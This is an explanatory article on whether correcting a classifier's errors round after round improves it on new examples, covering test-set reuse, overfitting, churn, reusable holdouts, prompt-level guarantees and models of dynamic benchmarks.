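# Does correcting a classifier's errors round after round improve it on new examples?

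## How error-driven rounds work and how they can mislead

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a chatbot's safety classifiers separate harmful messages from harmless ones. The category a classifier picks is its label. Developers measure how often a classifier is right by testing it on labelled examples, which are inputs for which people have already decided the correct label, called the reference label. The classifier misclassifies an example when its label differs from the reference label. Accuracy is the share of examples it labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it misclassifies.

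Classifiers rarely work well enough at the first attempt, so developers collect the errors, try to work out the cause, change something and test again. Each such cycle is a round. The practice assumes that the errors already found resemble those not yet found, so that fixing the known errors also fixes unknown ones. If that assumption is wrong, the list of known errors gets shorter while the classifier keeps failing at about the same rate on new examples.

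### A single round

The handbook of the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a programming library for working with text, contains one complete round in its chapter *Learning to Classify Text*. The task is to tell whether a first name is a man's or a woman's, and the starting classifier uses only the last letter. The developers set aside 1,000 names for inspecting errors and another 500 for a final test, and train the classifier on the rest. Among the 1,000 names, it labels Kathryn and Cindelyn male because names ending in "n" usually are, and Mitch and Aldrich female because names ending in "h" usually are. From these errors, the developers notice that names ending in "yn" are usually female and those ending in "ch" usually male, so they let the classifier use the last two letters as well and retrain it. Accuracy on the same 1,000 names rises from 76.5% to 78.2% by the chapter's account, although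 its printed output puts the starting point at 75%.

The retest used the same 1,000 names whose errors prompted the change, so it is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to other names.

In larger projects, developers need to keep a record of the errors they inspect. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for engineers, recommends reading about 100 misclassified examples and tallying the apparent causes before starting on a repair. If dogs account for 5% of a cat detector's errors, handling dogs perfectly would raise its accuracy from 90% to 90.5% at best. If they account for half, the ceiling is 95%. The tally can also reveal label noise, meaning reference labels that are wrong or open to dispute. Label noise makes up a larger share of the apparent errors as the classifier improves. In Ng's illustration, bad labels account for 0.6 percentage points of error, which is 6%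 of all errors at 90% accuracy and 30% at 98%. Developers who recheck only the labels of misclassified examples introduce a bias, because cases where the classifier agrees with a wrong label still count as correct.

What developers change after the inspection depends on the classifier, and there are broadly three options. The first is the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people train conventional safety classifiers by compiling thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from those examples without ever receiving the policy. Developers correct such a classifier by adding or relabelling examples and retraining it. The second option is to change the decision rules, either by adding an explicit rule that overrides the classifier's output in certain cases or, as with the two-letter endings, by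 changing the information the classifier uses to decide. The third and newest option is to change the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with the input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as part of their input each time they classify something, so a developer can edit the policy and test again without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

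A program can also edit the prompt. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, built a loop in which a language model receives 20 classified examples at a time, diagnoses which labels the current prompt confuses, writes rules to separate them and rewrites the prompt. The model receives correct cases as well as errors, because without them its new rules were too broad and caused errors on cases that the prompt already handled. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, the classifier had put a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". TREC files companies under "human beings", a convention that nobody could guess from the label names. From that single error the loop derived a rule about companies and other organisations that corrected more than 25 questions in the test data. Adding only the right answer for that one question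 to the prompt would have removed the same error from the list without correcting the others.

### Which examples serve which purpose

Careful developers divide their labelled examples by use. They inspect the errors in the development set and act on them. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the classifier, and nobody needs to read it. They don't use the fresh test set until all changes and choices are made. The names vary, though. NLTK calls the set for inspection a "dev-test set", and Ng splits what he calls the dev set into an "Eyeball" part and a "Blackbox" part. In Ng's example, a team with 5,000 labelled images and an error rate of 20% puts 500 of them in the Eyeball part, which gives it about 100 errors to read, and uses the other 4,500 only to compute scores. He separates the two parts because people fit their changes faster to the part they read. When the score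 on the Eyeball part climbs much faster than on the Blackbox part, the team needs new examples to read.

Once developers read the errors on a fresh test set and act on them, it becomes a second development set, and they no longer have a test set. Ng warns against using the test set even to decide whether to go back to last week's version. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, says that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use and recommends collecting new data to replace them.

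### Two kinds of overfitting

People commonly use the word "overfitting" for two different problems in this process. One is overfitting to the test set, which makes the measured score too high because earlier results on the same examples guided the changes. The other is overfitting to the errors found, in which the repairs fix the inspected mistakes but hardly lower the error rate on new examples.

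Inflated scores and repairs that fail on new examples can each occur without the other. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the top scorer can inflate its score without reading any errors. In Marchenko and Somov's *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments gained 1.9 points on the lowest-scoring group of comments, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would give the best of 36. A team that tests every revision on new data may report only uninflated scores and still spend months on repairs that do not carry over.

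Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on a development set of 1,000 examples. The developers read all 100 and revise the classifier. The revision fixes 80 of them and causes no new errors in the set, so 20 remain. The developers then run both versions on 1,000 new examples.

| | Before the revision | After the revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 90.0% | 98.0% | 8.0 points |
| Fresh test set | 90.0% | 90.6% | 0.6 points |

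The transfer ratio is the gain on fresh examples, which nobody had looked at, divided by the gain on the development set, which was used for tuning. Here it is 0.6 / 8.0 = 0.075. Errors fell by 80 on the development set and by 6 on the fresh set. A ratio of 1 would mean equal gains on both sets, and a negative ratio would mean that the revision made the classifier worse on fresh examples.

These figures show both kinds of overfitting. Reporting the classifier's accuracy as 98% overstates it by 7.4 points because of overfitting to the test set. The revision fixed four fifths of the known errors but raised accuracy on fresh examples by only 0.6 points, because it overfitted to the errors found. A fresh test set exposes both problems but prevents only the inflated score. A team that reports the fresh result of 90.6% gives the correct accuracy, but its classifier still gets 94 of every 1,000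 new examples wrong. To reduce these errors, the team has to make different repairs, with rules that cover more than the case at hand or more varied training examples.

The developers also ran the old version on the fresh examples. From the new version's 90.6% alone, they could not have told whether the repairs had failed to carry over or the fresh examples were harder. Ng raises the same difficulty for any two sets that come from different sources. His cat detector does well on pictures from websites but badly on the dim, low-resolution photographs that people take with their phones. This is a case of distribution shift, where the examples a classifier is used on differ from those it was built on. Testing the detector on fresh pictures from websites would not have revealed the problem.

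### Repairs that break something else

A net gain of 6 examples in 1,000 leaves open how many examples changed. A regression is an example that the classifier got right before a change and wrong after it. Churn is the number of examples whose correctness changed in either direction. In the fresh set above, the revision may have repaired 6 examples and broken none. It may also have repaired all 100 old errors and introduced 94 new ones, so the churn lies anywhere between 6 and 194. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, make the same calculation for a rise from 90% to 91%, which is compatible with changes to anything from 1% to 19% of the predictions. (They count changed predictions, which comes to the same thing when there are only two labels. With more labels, a prediction can move from one wrong answer to another.)

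In research on model updates, repairs are called "positive flips" and regressions "negative flips" (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020). Published regression rates may not be directly comparable, because papers use different denominators. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) divides the regressions by all examples, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the examples that the old model got right. If the old model got 900 of 1,000 examples right and the new model gets 40 of those 900 wrong, the regression rate is 4.0% by the first definition and 4.4% by the second. A team that retests only known errors will find no regressions, because the old model got all of those examples wrong.

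Wu, Ngai and Carpuat (2004) gave an early warning about this kind of damage in *Why Nitpicking Works*. They wrote that most error-correction methods could not be relied on to improve a classifier on unseen data, and that, depending on the test set, they were "as likely to degrade accuracy as to improve it". They based this on what researchers had been telling one another after public competitions in language processing, not on a count of experiments. The explanation behind it is still a good one. When a classifier is already accurate, its errors are few and scattered, so a corrective rule is based on little evidence and could turn many correct answers into errors.

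As a remedy, Wu and colleagues kept a rule only if it corrected more than a set number of training cases (15, say) and spoiled none. They tested this on eight models that picked out the names of people, places and organisations in Dutch, English, German and Spanish text. All eight improved, by between 0.02 and 0.41 points on a 100-point scale. Looser variants, which accepted a rule if it fixed more cases than it broke, gave less steady and generally lower results. These 2004 classifiers used hand-designed features, so applying the even odds to a present-day system would require new evidence. The same worry now applies to prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested automatic prompt revision on four tasks and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*.

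### Two comparisons

A round of error correction can improve a classifier on fresh examples and still be a poor use of effort. Comparing the revised classifier with the unrevised one shows whether the round helped, but not whether reading the errors was the reason, because more labelled data of almost any kind tends to help a classifier that has too little. Testing that requires comparing the revised classifier with the same starting classifier given an equal number of ordinary examples, not selected for being errors. If 100 ordinary examples also bring the classifier in the table to 90.6%, searching for errors was no better than plain data collection, and if they bring it to 91%, searching for errors was worse.

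Collecting errors takes more labelling than collecting the same number of ordinary examples. At an error rate of 10%, developers have to label about 1,000 examples to find 100 errors, and at 5%, by Ng's arithmetic, about 2,000. A comparison based on equal labelling effort would therefore let the competing approach train on all 1,000 labelled examples in the 10% case. People can find errors faster by writing examples meant to fool the current classifier (adversarial data collection), but this also changes the kind of examples used for training. The argument for training on errors is that a classifier that is right nine times in ten already handles most ordinary examples and may have little to learn from them.

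Error-driven rounds can improve on the starting prompt without beating a prompt that contains randomly chosen labelled examples. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the classifier, the error-driven prompts of Cui and colleagues averaged 85.55% on fresh examples across eight tasks, 5.25 points more than the bare prompt they started from. A prompt containing 20 random labelled examples averaged 85.6%. Results varied by task, with the error-driven prompt ahead on the TREC questions, by 90.0% to 87.8%, and behind on a task with 60 categories, by 87.8% to 90.1%. The random-example prompt also needed much less labelled data, since the error-driven loop had up to 200 training examples, plus a validation set of about 100 for choosing among its prompts.

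## What statistics says about reused and fresh test sets

A score on a fresh test set is an estimate, because any sample of examples can be easier or harder than usual. In the earlier example, the revised classifier gained 0.6 points on 1,000 fresh examples, which could be luck. To measure such small gains reliably, developers need to know how large a test set must be, how much larger it must be if they reuse it every round, and how best to compare two versions.

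### Testing one classifier once

Suppose developers want to know a classifier's accuracy to within 2 points and accept a 5% risk of a larger miss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives a sufficient number of examples. Write p for the true accuracy, p̂ for the accuracy on n test examples and ε for the margin. Then

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

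Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.69 / 0.0008, or about 4,600 examples. Halving the margin quadruples the number. This number is conservative because the inequality makes no assumption about the accuracy itself. If developers already know that a classifier is about 90% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives only about 860.

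The calculation is valid only if the examples are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive and the developers finish the classifier before they learn anything from the sample. Correcting errors in rounds breaks the second condition whenever the developers reuse a test set.

### Testing in each of 20 rounds

The obvious solution is to use a new test set for every round. Over 20 rounds, the probability that at least one score is misleading is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). To keep the total risk to at most 5%, the developers can allow each test a 0.25% risk. Each round then needs ln(800) / 0.0008, or about 8,400 examples, and all 20 need about 167,000.

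A single hidden set can do the same job with far fewer. Suppose a program holds the labelled examples and tells the developers only whether each version passed or failed. The version they build in round 2 depends on the result of round 1, so it depends on the sample, and the simple calculation no longer applies. The number of versions they could build is limited, though. There is one possible version in round 1, two in round 2 (one following a pass, one following a fail), four in round 3, and just under 2^20, about a million, over 20 rounds. Nobody writes this list down, but it doesn't depend on which examples end up in the test set, so the union bound covers every version on it. The hidden set needs

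ln(2 · 2^20 / 0.05) / 0.0008 ≈ 22,000 examples

The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible versions, so each extra round doubles the possible versions but adds only about 870 examples. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) used this argument to build a testing system, described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. They also noticed that fewer examples are needed if the developers replace the hidden set as soon as a version passes. Every earlier version tested on the current set must then have failed, so there are 20 possible versions instead of a million.

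| Arrangement for 20 rounds (2-point margin, 5% risk) | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| A fresh set every round | 167,000 |
| One hidden set, no results until the end | 8,400 |
| One hidden set, pass or fail after each round | 22,000 |
| A hidden set that developers replace after the first pass | 8,400 per set |
| One hidden set, score to a tenth of a point after each round | 169,000 |

The last row shows that the number of examples needed depends heavily on the form of the answer. A score reported to a tenth of a point has 1,001 possible values instead of two. If we count the histories in the same way, a reused set then needs slightly more examples than 20 fresh sets.

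### Why reading the errors removes the saving

Developers who read the errors learn at least which of the n test examples the classifier got wrong. There are 2^n possible patterns of errors, so the number of possible histories now grows with the test set. Each additional example adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the exponent of the bound for the extra histories and subtracts only 2ε² (0.0008) for the extra evidence. Enlarging the test set therefore never tightens the bound, and the calculation gives no guarantee at any size.

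The score may still be accurate without a guarantee if developers read the errors and draw sensible general lessons from them. There is no guarantee because the calculation also has to allow for developers who write one exception for each error, which could bring the score to 100% on the set while changing nothing on other inputs.

In practice, developers can use the split Ng recommends, with one set for reading errors and another only for scores. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, built ease.ml/meter, a system that enforces this split. Developers have full access to an open set, while the system encrypts the test set. After each round, it reports only which range (one of five, say) contains the gap between accuracy on the open set and accuracy on the test set. If the gap is wide, developers collect new examples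 for reading errors. For 10 rounds with a 1-point margin and a 1% risk, this takes 108,000 hidden examples, compared with a total of 380,000 if each round uses a fresh test set. The guarantee no longer holds if information about the test set leaks in other ways, for example if the people who label the test examples discuss them with the developers.

### Systems that limit what a test set reveals

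Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout (hidden test set). When a developer asks how accurate a version is, their algorithm, Thresholdout, computes its accuracy on both the training set and the holdout. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. The threshold is also slightly random, and together the two sources of noise hide the influence of any single holdout example.

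With high probability, every answer within the budget is close to the true accuracy, however the developer chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to get more than half of new examples right. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the strongest 500. This classifier scored above 63% on the ordinary holdout. Thresholdout's estimates were off by no more than about 4 points, the threshold they had set for the experiment.

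That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For 20 questions, a 2-point margin and a 5% risk, the theorem's constants require about 28 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. The result is useful for showing how slowly the required number of examples can grow with the number of questions. A team planning 20 rounds would do better with the pass-or-fail arrangement, which needs 22,000 examples.

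Machine learning competitions have the same problem on a larger scale, since teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed releasing a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a step of 1 point, a score can improve only about 100 times, even over thousands of submissions, which keeps the number of possible score histories small. After k submissions on n examples, the error of the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This guarantee covers only the best score so far.

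On a leaderboard that releases every score, the error can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard greatly overrated this vote, which was no better than guessing on other examples, while the Ladder's score stayed close to the truth. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, however, the two leaderboards produced almost the same ranking because the participants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. This may help explain why long-used benchmarks have been more reliable than the worst case would suggest.

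The Ladder's protection weakens when one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company would face a similar problem if its teams tested separately against one hidden set and then shared what they learned.

Renggli and colleagues' system, ease.ml/ci, applies these ideas to continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every software change before accepting it. A team writes down a condition, such as that the new version must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one, or must change at most 10% of its predictions. The system computes how many labelled examples the condition requires, returns pass or fail for each version, and prompts the team for a new test set when the old one has served its planned number of tests.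 The developers may then read the old set and use it for development. The system guarantees, with a probability the team chooses, that all the pass-or-fail decisions made on one set are correct to within the stated margin.

For 32 versions and 99.99% reliability, checking whether accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold takes 6,279 examples with a 5-point margin and about 157,000 with a 1-point margin. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical, since two to four engineers can produce them in a day at 2 seconds each. That pace seems plausible for simple pictures but much less plausible for long conversations under a detailed safety policy. Renggli and colleagues also replayed eight successive versions of an emotion classifier from a competition. The developer would have wanted the last version accepted, but all three conditions they tried kept the seventh, which was consistent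 with the test accuracies.

Counting every possible history is stricter than necessary when most changes are improvements or successive versions are very similar. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) therefore pass each approved version's error allowance on to later versions. They study updates to medical software, where test data are scarce.

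### Gains that are only chance

Few teams use any of these systems. Most keep the version that scores best, which can make the classifier appear to improve when it hasn't.

Suppose ten versions all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developers test them on the same 500 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points, from chance. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the top-scoring version appears about 92% accurate, which is 2 points too high. With 100 versions, the inflation would be 3.4 points. These are upper estimates, because versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same examples, which makes their scores correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, the highest of ten scores is only about 1 point too high on average. Testing the top-scoring version once on fresh examples removes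 this inflation.

Even with a fresh test set for every attempt, stopping at the first passing score can overstate a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 88%, and a team will release it once it scores 90% on 400 examples. The team draws a new test set for each attempt, but its repairs between attempts don't change the accuracy. The standard deviation of each score is 1.62 points, so each attempt has an 11% chance of passing. The chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.89^5, or about 44%. This uses the normal approximation; the exact figure is 48% if 360 correct answers are enough to pass and 39% if the team requires more than 360. A version that passes this way scores 90.8% on average, which overstates its accuracy by 2.8 points. The team would also believe that its last repair worked. To keep the chance of passing at 5% over five attempts, the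 team would have to raise the passing score to about 91.8%.

Researchers ran into this problem in legal document review, where lawyers train a classifier to find the documents they must hand over to the other side. Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues (2013) described it in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness*. In a follow-up, *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013), the same four researchers explain that measured effectiveness fluctuates around the true value as training continues. A team that checks the same test set repeatedly and stops when the measurement first reaches the target is therefore more likely to stop at an overestimate. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) covers fresh samples. Reviewers who fail a test add the failed sample to the training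 data, continue the review, and draw another sample until one passes, which also biases the result toward an overestimate.

Bagdouri and colleagues recommend that developers use whatever methods they like until they have committed to a final classifier, and only then draw a random sample and test once. They also advise choosing the sample size last, because it takes fewer examples to show that a classifier passes if it is well above the required level. By the normal approximation, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92% needs about 1,300 examples for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it beats 90%. One with a true accuracy of 95% needs about 180. However, a failed test can be expensive, and repeating it until it passes would bring the bias back.

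Retesting only the known errors is also misleading because some classifiers, including many that run on language models, give different answers to the same input on different runs. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, a classifier always gets 850 right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets the remaining 100 right half the time. A first run produces about 100 errors, 50 of them from the random group. If the developers change nothing and rerun those 100 errors, about 25 will come out right, so a quarter of the errors will appear fixed. But if they rerun the whole set, about 25 of the random examples that were right the first time will now be wrong, and accuracy will still be about 90%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to the regressions that an update causes.

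Label noise has the same effect even when the classifier always gives the same answer. If a two-category classifier is truly wrong on 60 of 1,000 examples and the labellers make mistakes 5% of the time, the developers will see about 104 apparent errors, 47 of which are labelling mistakes. If other people independently relabel just those 104, only about 56 will still look like errors, even though the classifier has not changed. Relabelling the whole set would again give about 104. Developers can guard against both problems by retesting every example, or by running the old version again alongside the new one to see how many errors disappear without any correction.

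### Running both versions on the same fresh set

Comparing a new version's score with an old score from a different sample combines the random error of both samples. In a paired design, developers run both versions on the same fresh examples and compare the results one by one. Examples that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the measured gain. The gain is the share of examples repaired minus the share broken, and its uncertainty comes almost entirely from those repaired and broken examples.

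With c for churn and g for the gain, both as fractions, the difference on a single example has a variance of c − g². For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, developers need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (c − g²) / g²

If a revision repairs 3% of examples and breaks 2%, the churn is 5% and the gain is 1 point, so the formula gives about 3,900 examples. Testing the two versions on separate sets would take about 13,500 examples for each version if accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. With a churn of 10% and the same gain, the paired design needs about 7,800 examples, so a revision that changes many answers for a small net gain takes more examples to assess than one that changes few answers for the same gain.

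By the same reasoning, whether luck could explain the 0.6-point gain in the earlier example depends on how many of the 1,000 fresh examples the revision repaired and how many it broke. If it repaired 6 and broke none, luck is an unlikely explanation, because six changes would all go the same way only 3% of the time if repairs and breakages were equally probable. If it repaired 100 and broke 94, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 in one direction or the other, so a difference of 6 is not evidence of improvement.

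Blum and Hardt ran paired tests on the top ten entries of the photo competition, using 8,400 examples that had not been used for the public ranking. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader.

Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. Renggli and colleagues point out that an example on which the two versions agree contributes nothing to the difference between them, so it doesn't need a label. In a two-category task with 5% churn, the developers could run both versions on 3,900 unlabelled examples and label only the 195 or so on which they disagree. This would measure the gain in accuracy, but not the accuracy of either version.

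### Guarantees for prompts

The argument about reading errors counted everything developers might learn. For a classifier whose only changeable part is a prompt, it is possible to count the prompts instead. Before looking at the data, a developer uses a language model to assign each possible prompt a probability P, high for short and natural wording and low for long or odd wording. Each prompt then receives a share of the accepted risk in proportion to P, and the sample size becomes

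n ≥ (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/P)) / (2ε²)

This covers all prompts at once, so it holds however the developers found theirs, even if they read every error in the set.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a refined version of this idea, known as a PAC-Bayes bound, to hate speech detection with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automatic procedure edited prompts in response to past predictions, using only 150 to 300 examples. Optimizing for a low bound produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% on the examples used for tuning and 11.2% on test examples. Its bound, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a 30-word prompt with 8.7% error in tuning and 14.1% on the test. Its bound was 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The test errors had overlapping confidence intervals,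 so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter prompt is better.

A guarantee of less than 47% error is of little use for a classifier that is wrong 11% of the time, and Madras and colleagues accept that their bound is too loose to rely on by itself. They note that Akinwande and colleagues came within a few points of the true error in 2023, with far more data. The guarantee suits error-driven rounds badly because each added rule increases the number of examples the simple formula requires. For a 2-point margin and a 5% risk, "Is this hate speech?" would need about 26,000 examples and the 30-word prompt about 109,000. A prompt that had grown to 1,000 words, one rule per discovered error, would need about 3.5 million if its wording were as predictable as that of the 30-word prompt. Long prompts may still work well on new inputs, but developers need a hidden or fresh test set to establish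 that.

The guarantee also requires the developers to set the probabilities without using the examples on which they measure the error. One of the bounds Madras and colleagues report used a starting text fitted to prompts from an earlier run on the same task, so it is valid only if that run used different examples. Like every formula above, the bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. If users start writing differently, or people find new ways around a safety classifier, the guarantee covers only the old kinds of input.

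## Mathematical models of the loop and how many rounds help

Developers can use the formulas for test sets to work out how precisely they can measure a gain, but not whether another round will produce one, which depends on how the round changes the classifier. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) modeled repeated rounds of correction mathematically. They designed the model for benchmarks to which people keep adding examples that fool the current classifiers, but it also fits a team that retrains its own classifier on the errors it finds. In this model, three rounds can reduce the error rate sharply, but further rounds, however many, may not reduce it any more.

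### The model

Let D be the whole population of inputs that the classifier should handle, each weighted by how common it is. Let D₀ be the data the developers start with, which may lack some kinds of input. Each round t, counted from 0, has three steps:

- Training: a learner produces a classifier hₜ from the current training mixture Dₜ. The error rate of hₜ on that mixture is at most ε.
- Collecting errors: annotators return Eₜ, which contains all the inputs in D that hₜ misclassifies, in their natural proportions.
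- Mixing: the next training mixture, Dₜ₊₁, contains D₀ and the error collections E₀ to Eₜ in equal parts.

After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each input and the majority wins. ε reflects the skill of the people who build the classifiers, and it stays the same in every round. For now, we assume that all labels are correct and a perfect classifier exists, so the error rate could in principle reach zero. The aim is to get well below ε, because the last few percent of errors may include cases that matter a great deal in practice.

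### A perfect learner needs three rounds

Suppose first that ε is zero, so the learner makes no errors on its training mixture. The classifier h₀ can still fail on inputs that are missing from D₀. The annotators add all these inputs to the mixture, so h₁ and every later classifier get them right. Therefore, no two classifiers misclassify the same input. A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong on the same input, so it is never wrong.

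The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular classifier is reliable. The classifiers' sets of errors don't overlap, so their error rates add up to at most 100%, and no more than ten of them can have an error rate above 10%. But the most recent classifier could be one of them.

### An imperfect learner can stall

If ε is above zero, errors can recur, but three rounds still limit how often. Assume for simplicity that D₀ is the same as D. Then h₀ misclassifies at most ε of all inputs. Half of the mixture for h₁ is original data and half is the errors of h₀. Since h₁ has an error rate of at most ε on the whole mixture, its error rate on either half is at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the error rate of h₂ is at most 3ε on each third of its mixture. This limits how often two classifiers fail together:

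- h₀ and h₁: ε · 2ε = 2ε²
- h₀ and h₂: ε · 3ε = 3ε²
- h₁ and h₂: 2ε · 3ε = 6ε²

The vote is wrong only where two classifiers are both wrong, so its error rate is at most 11ε². If the starting data differ from the full population, this limit rises by 8ε times a measure of the difference.

Shirali and colleagues state this result as an error "of order ε²", which leaves out the constant. For a starting error rate of ε = 10%, ε² is 1%, but the constant in their proof raises the guaranteed limit to 11%, which is worse than the starting point. The constant is larger than it needs to be, since h₁ cannot reach 2ε on both halves at once and h₂ cannot reach 3ε on more than one third. Accounting for this lowers the limit to 6ε², or 6%.

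They also proved that for any number of rounds, and any weighting of the data and the votes, the vote's error rate is at least ε²/8 in some cases. The table lists the limits they proved, including those for a nested design with nine rounds.

| | ε = 10% | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, error at most 11ε² | 11% | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Any number of rounds, worst case at least ε²/8 | 0.125% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
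| Nested design, error at most 543ε³ | 54% | 6.8% | 0.05% |
| Nested design, worst case at least ε³/2 | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

The upper and lower limits are so far apart that the theory doesn't predict where a real project will level off. For a team that starts at 10%, levelling off at 0.125% would be a very good result.

### How a classifier forgets

The stall occurs because each collection of errors becomes a smaller part of the training mixture as the rounds go on. With ε = 0.1, the worst case that Shirali and colleagues constructed needs only 800 equally common inputs. Each of the first 20 classifiers gets 20 of them wrong, including one that every classifier gets wrong and 19 that no other classifier does. The shared input makes up 5% of each error collection, so a new classifier can get it wrong again and still be right on 95% of every earlier collection and 97.5% of the original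 data. Every classifier therefore stays within the 10% error limit without learning the shared input.

From the 21st round on, the learner can reuse an old classifier with all 20 of its errors, because the collection that records them is now less than 5% of the mixture. No vote can correct an input that every classifier gets wrong, so the error rate stays at 1 in 800, which is ε²/8. A learner that made different errors could do better. The construction proves only that low average error on the mixture doesn't guarantee that the error rate will keep falling.

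Forgetting is a more serious problem for teams that deploy their latest classifier instead of a vote, as most do. The original data make up half of the second mixture, a third of the third, and so on, so the limit on a classifier's error rate on those data rises by ε each round. At ε = 0.1, the third classifier could misclassify 30% of ordinary inputs, and from the tenth onward there is no guarantee. Developers can keep the limit from rising by giving the original data a fixed share of every mixture. If that share is one half, the limit stays at 2ε.

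### Nesting the rounds

The nested design lowers the floor by treating a whole three-round process as a single step. The team runs three rounds and takes a vote, and annotators collect the errors of that vote. The team adds these errors to the original data, runs three more rounds, and takes a second vote. It then runs a third set of three rounds on the original data plus the errors of both earlier votes, takes a third vote, and combines the three votes by voting again.

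The second layer reduces the error from order ε² to order ε³, not to the ε⁴ that squaring it again would give. The first vote is wrong on a share of inputs of order ε². The second group of classifiers trains on those inputs, but its vote may still be wrong on up to a 9ε share of them, so both votes are wrong on a share of all inputs of order ε³.

Because of the constant of 543, this guarantee is better than the one for three plain rounds only if ε is below about 2%. The design is also slow, because the groups must work one after another. If they worked in parallel, annotators might find the same errors in each. Shirali and colleagues did not analyse deeper nesting, since the number of rounds triples with each layer and they knew of no human project with more than 20 rounds.

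### Wrong labels accumulate

So far, every label has been correct. Suppose instead that a share q of the inputs has labels no better than coin tosses, for example because annotators disagree about them. Any classifier gets about half of these wrong. If q is 10% and ε is 2%, the first classifier's errors include 5 percentage points from the coin-toss inputs and at most 2 points from all others. At least 71% of the collected errors then have no right answer to learn. Mixed half and half with the original data, they raise the share of coin-toss inputs in the training data from 10% to at least 41%. In general, the share after one round is at least

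q/2 + ½ · 1 / (1 + 2ε/q)

This problem is worse for a more accurate learner, because it makes fewer genuine errors and so noise makes up a larger share of the errors collected. With ε at 0.5%, the coin-toss inputs make up at least 91% of them. Shirali and colleagues proved that whenever q exceeds ε, such inputs keep a substantial share of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to q/ε. A classifier trained on this mixture may do unexpectedly badly on inputs with clear labels.

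Boosting, a family of methods that automate error correction, has a similar weakness that researchers have long known about. AdaBoost, the best-known of these methods, trains a series of simple classifiers. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the combined vote gets wrong and trains the next classifier on the reweighted data. It doesn't stall when the labels are correct. In a version that Shirali and colleagues analysed, the error rate after t steps is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2). For ε = 0.1, this bound is 4% after 10 steps and 0.2% after 20. They consider this version impractical when people collect the errors, because setting the weights requires a sum over every possible input.

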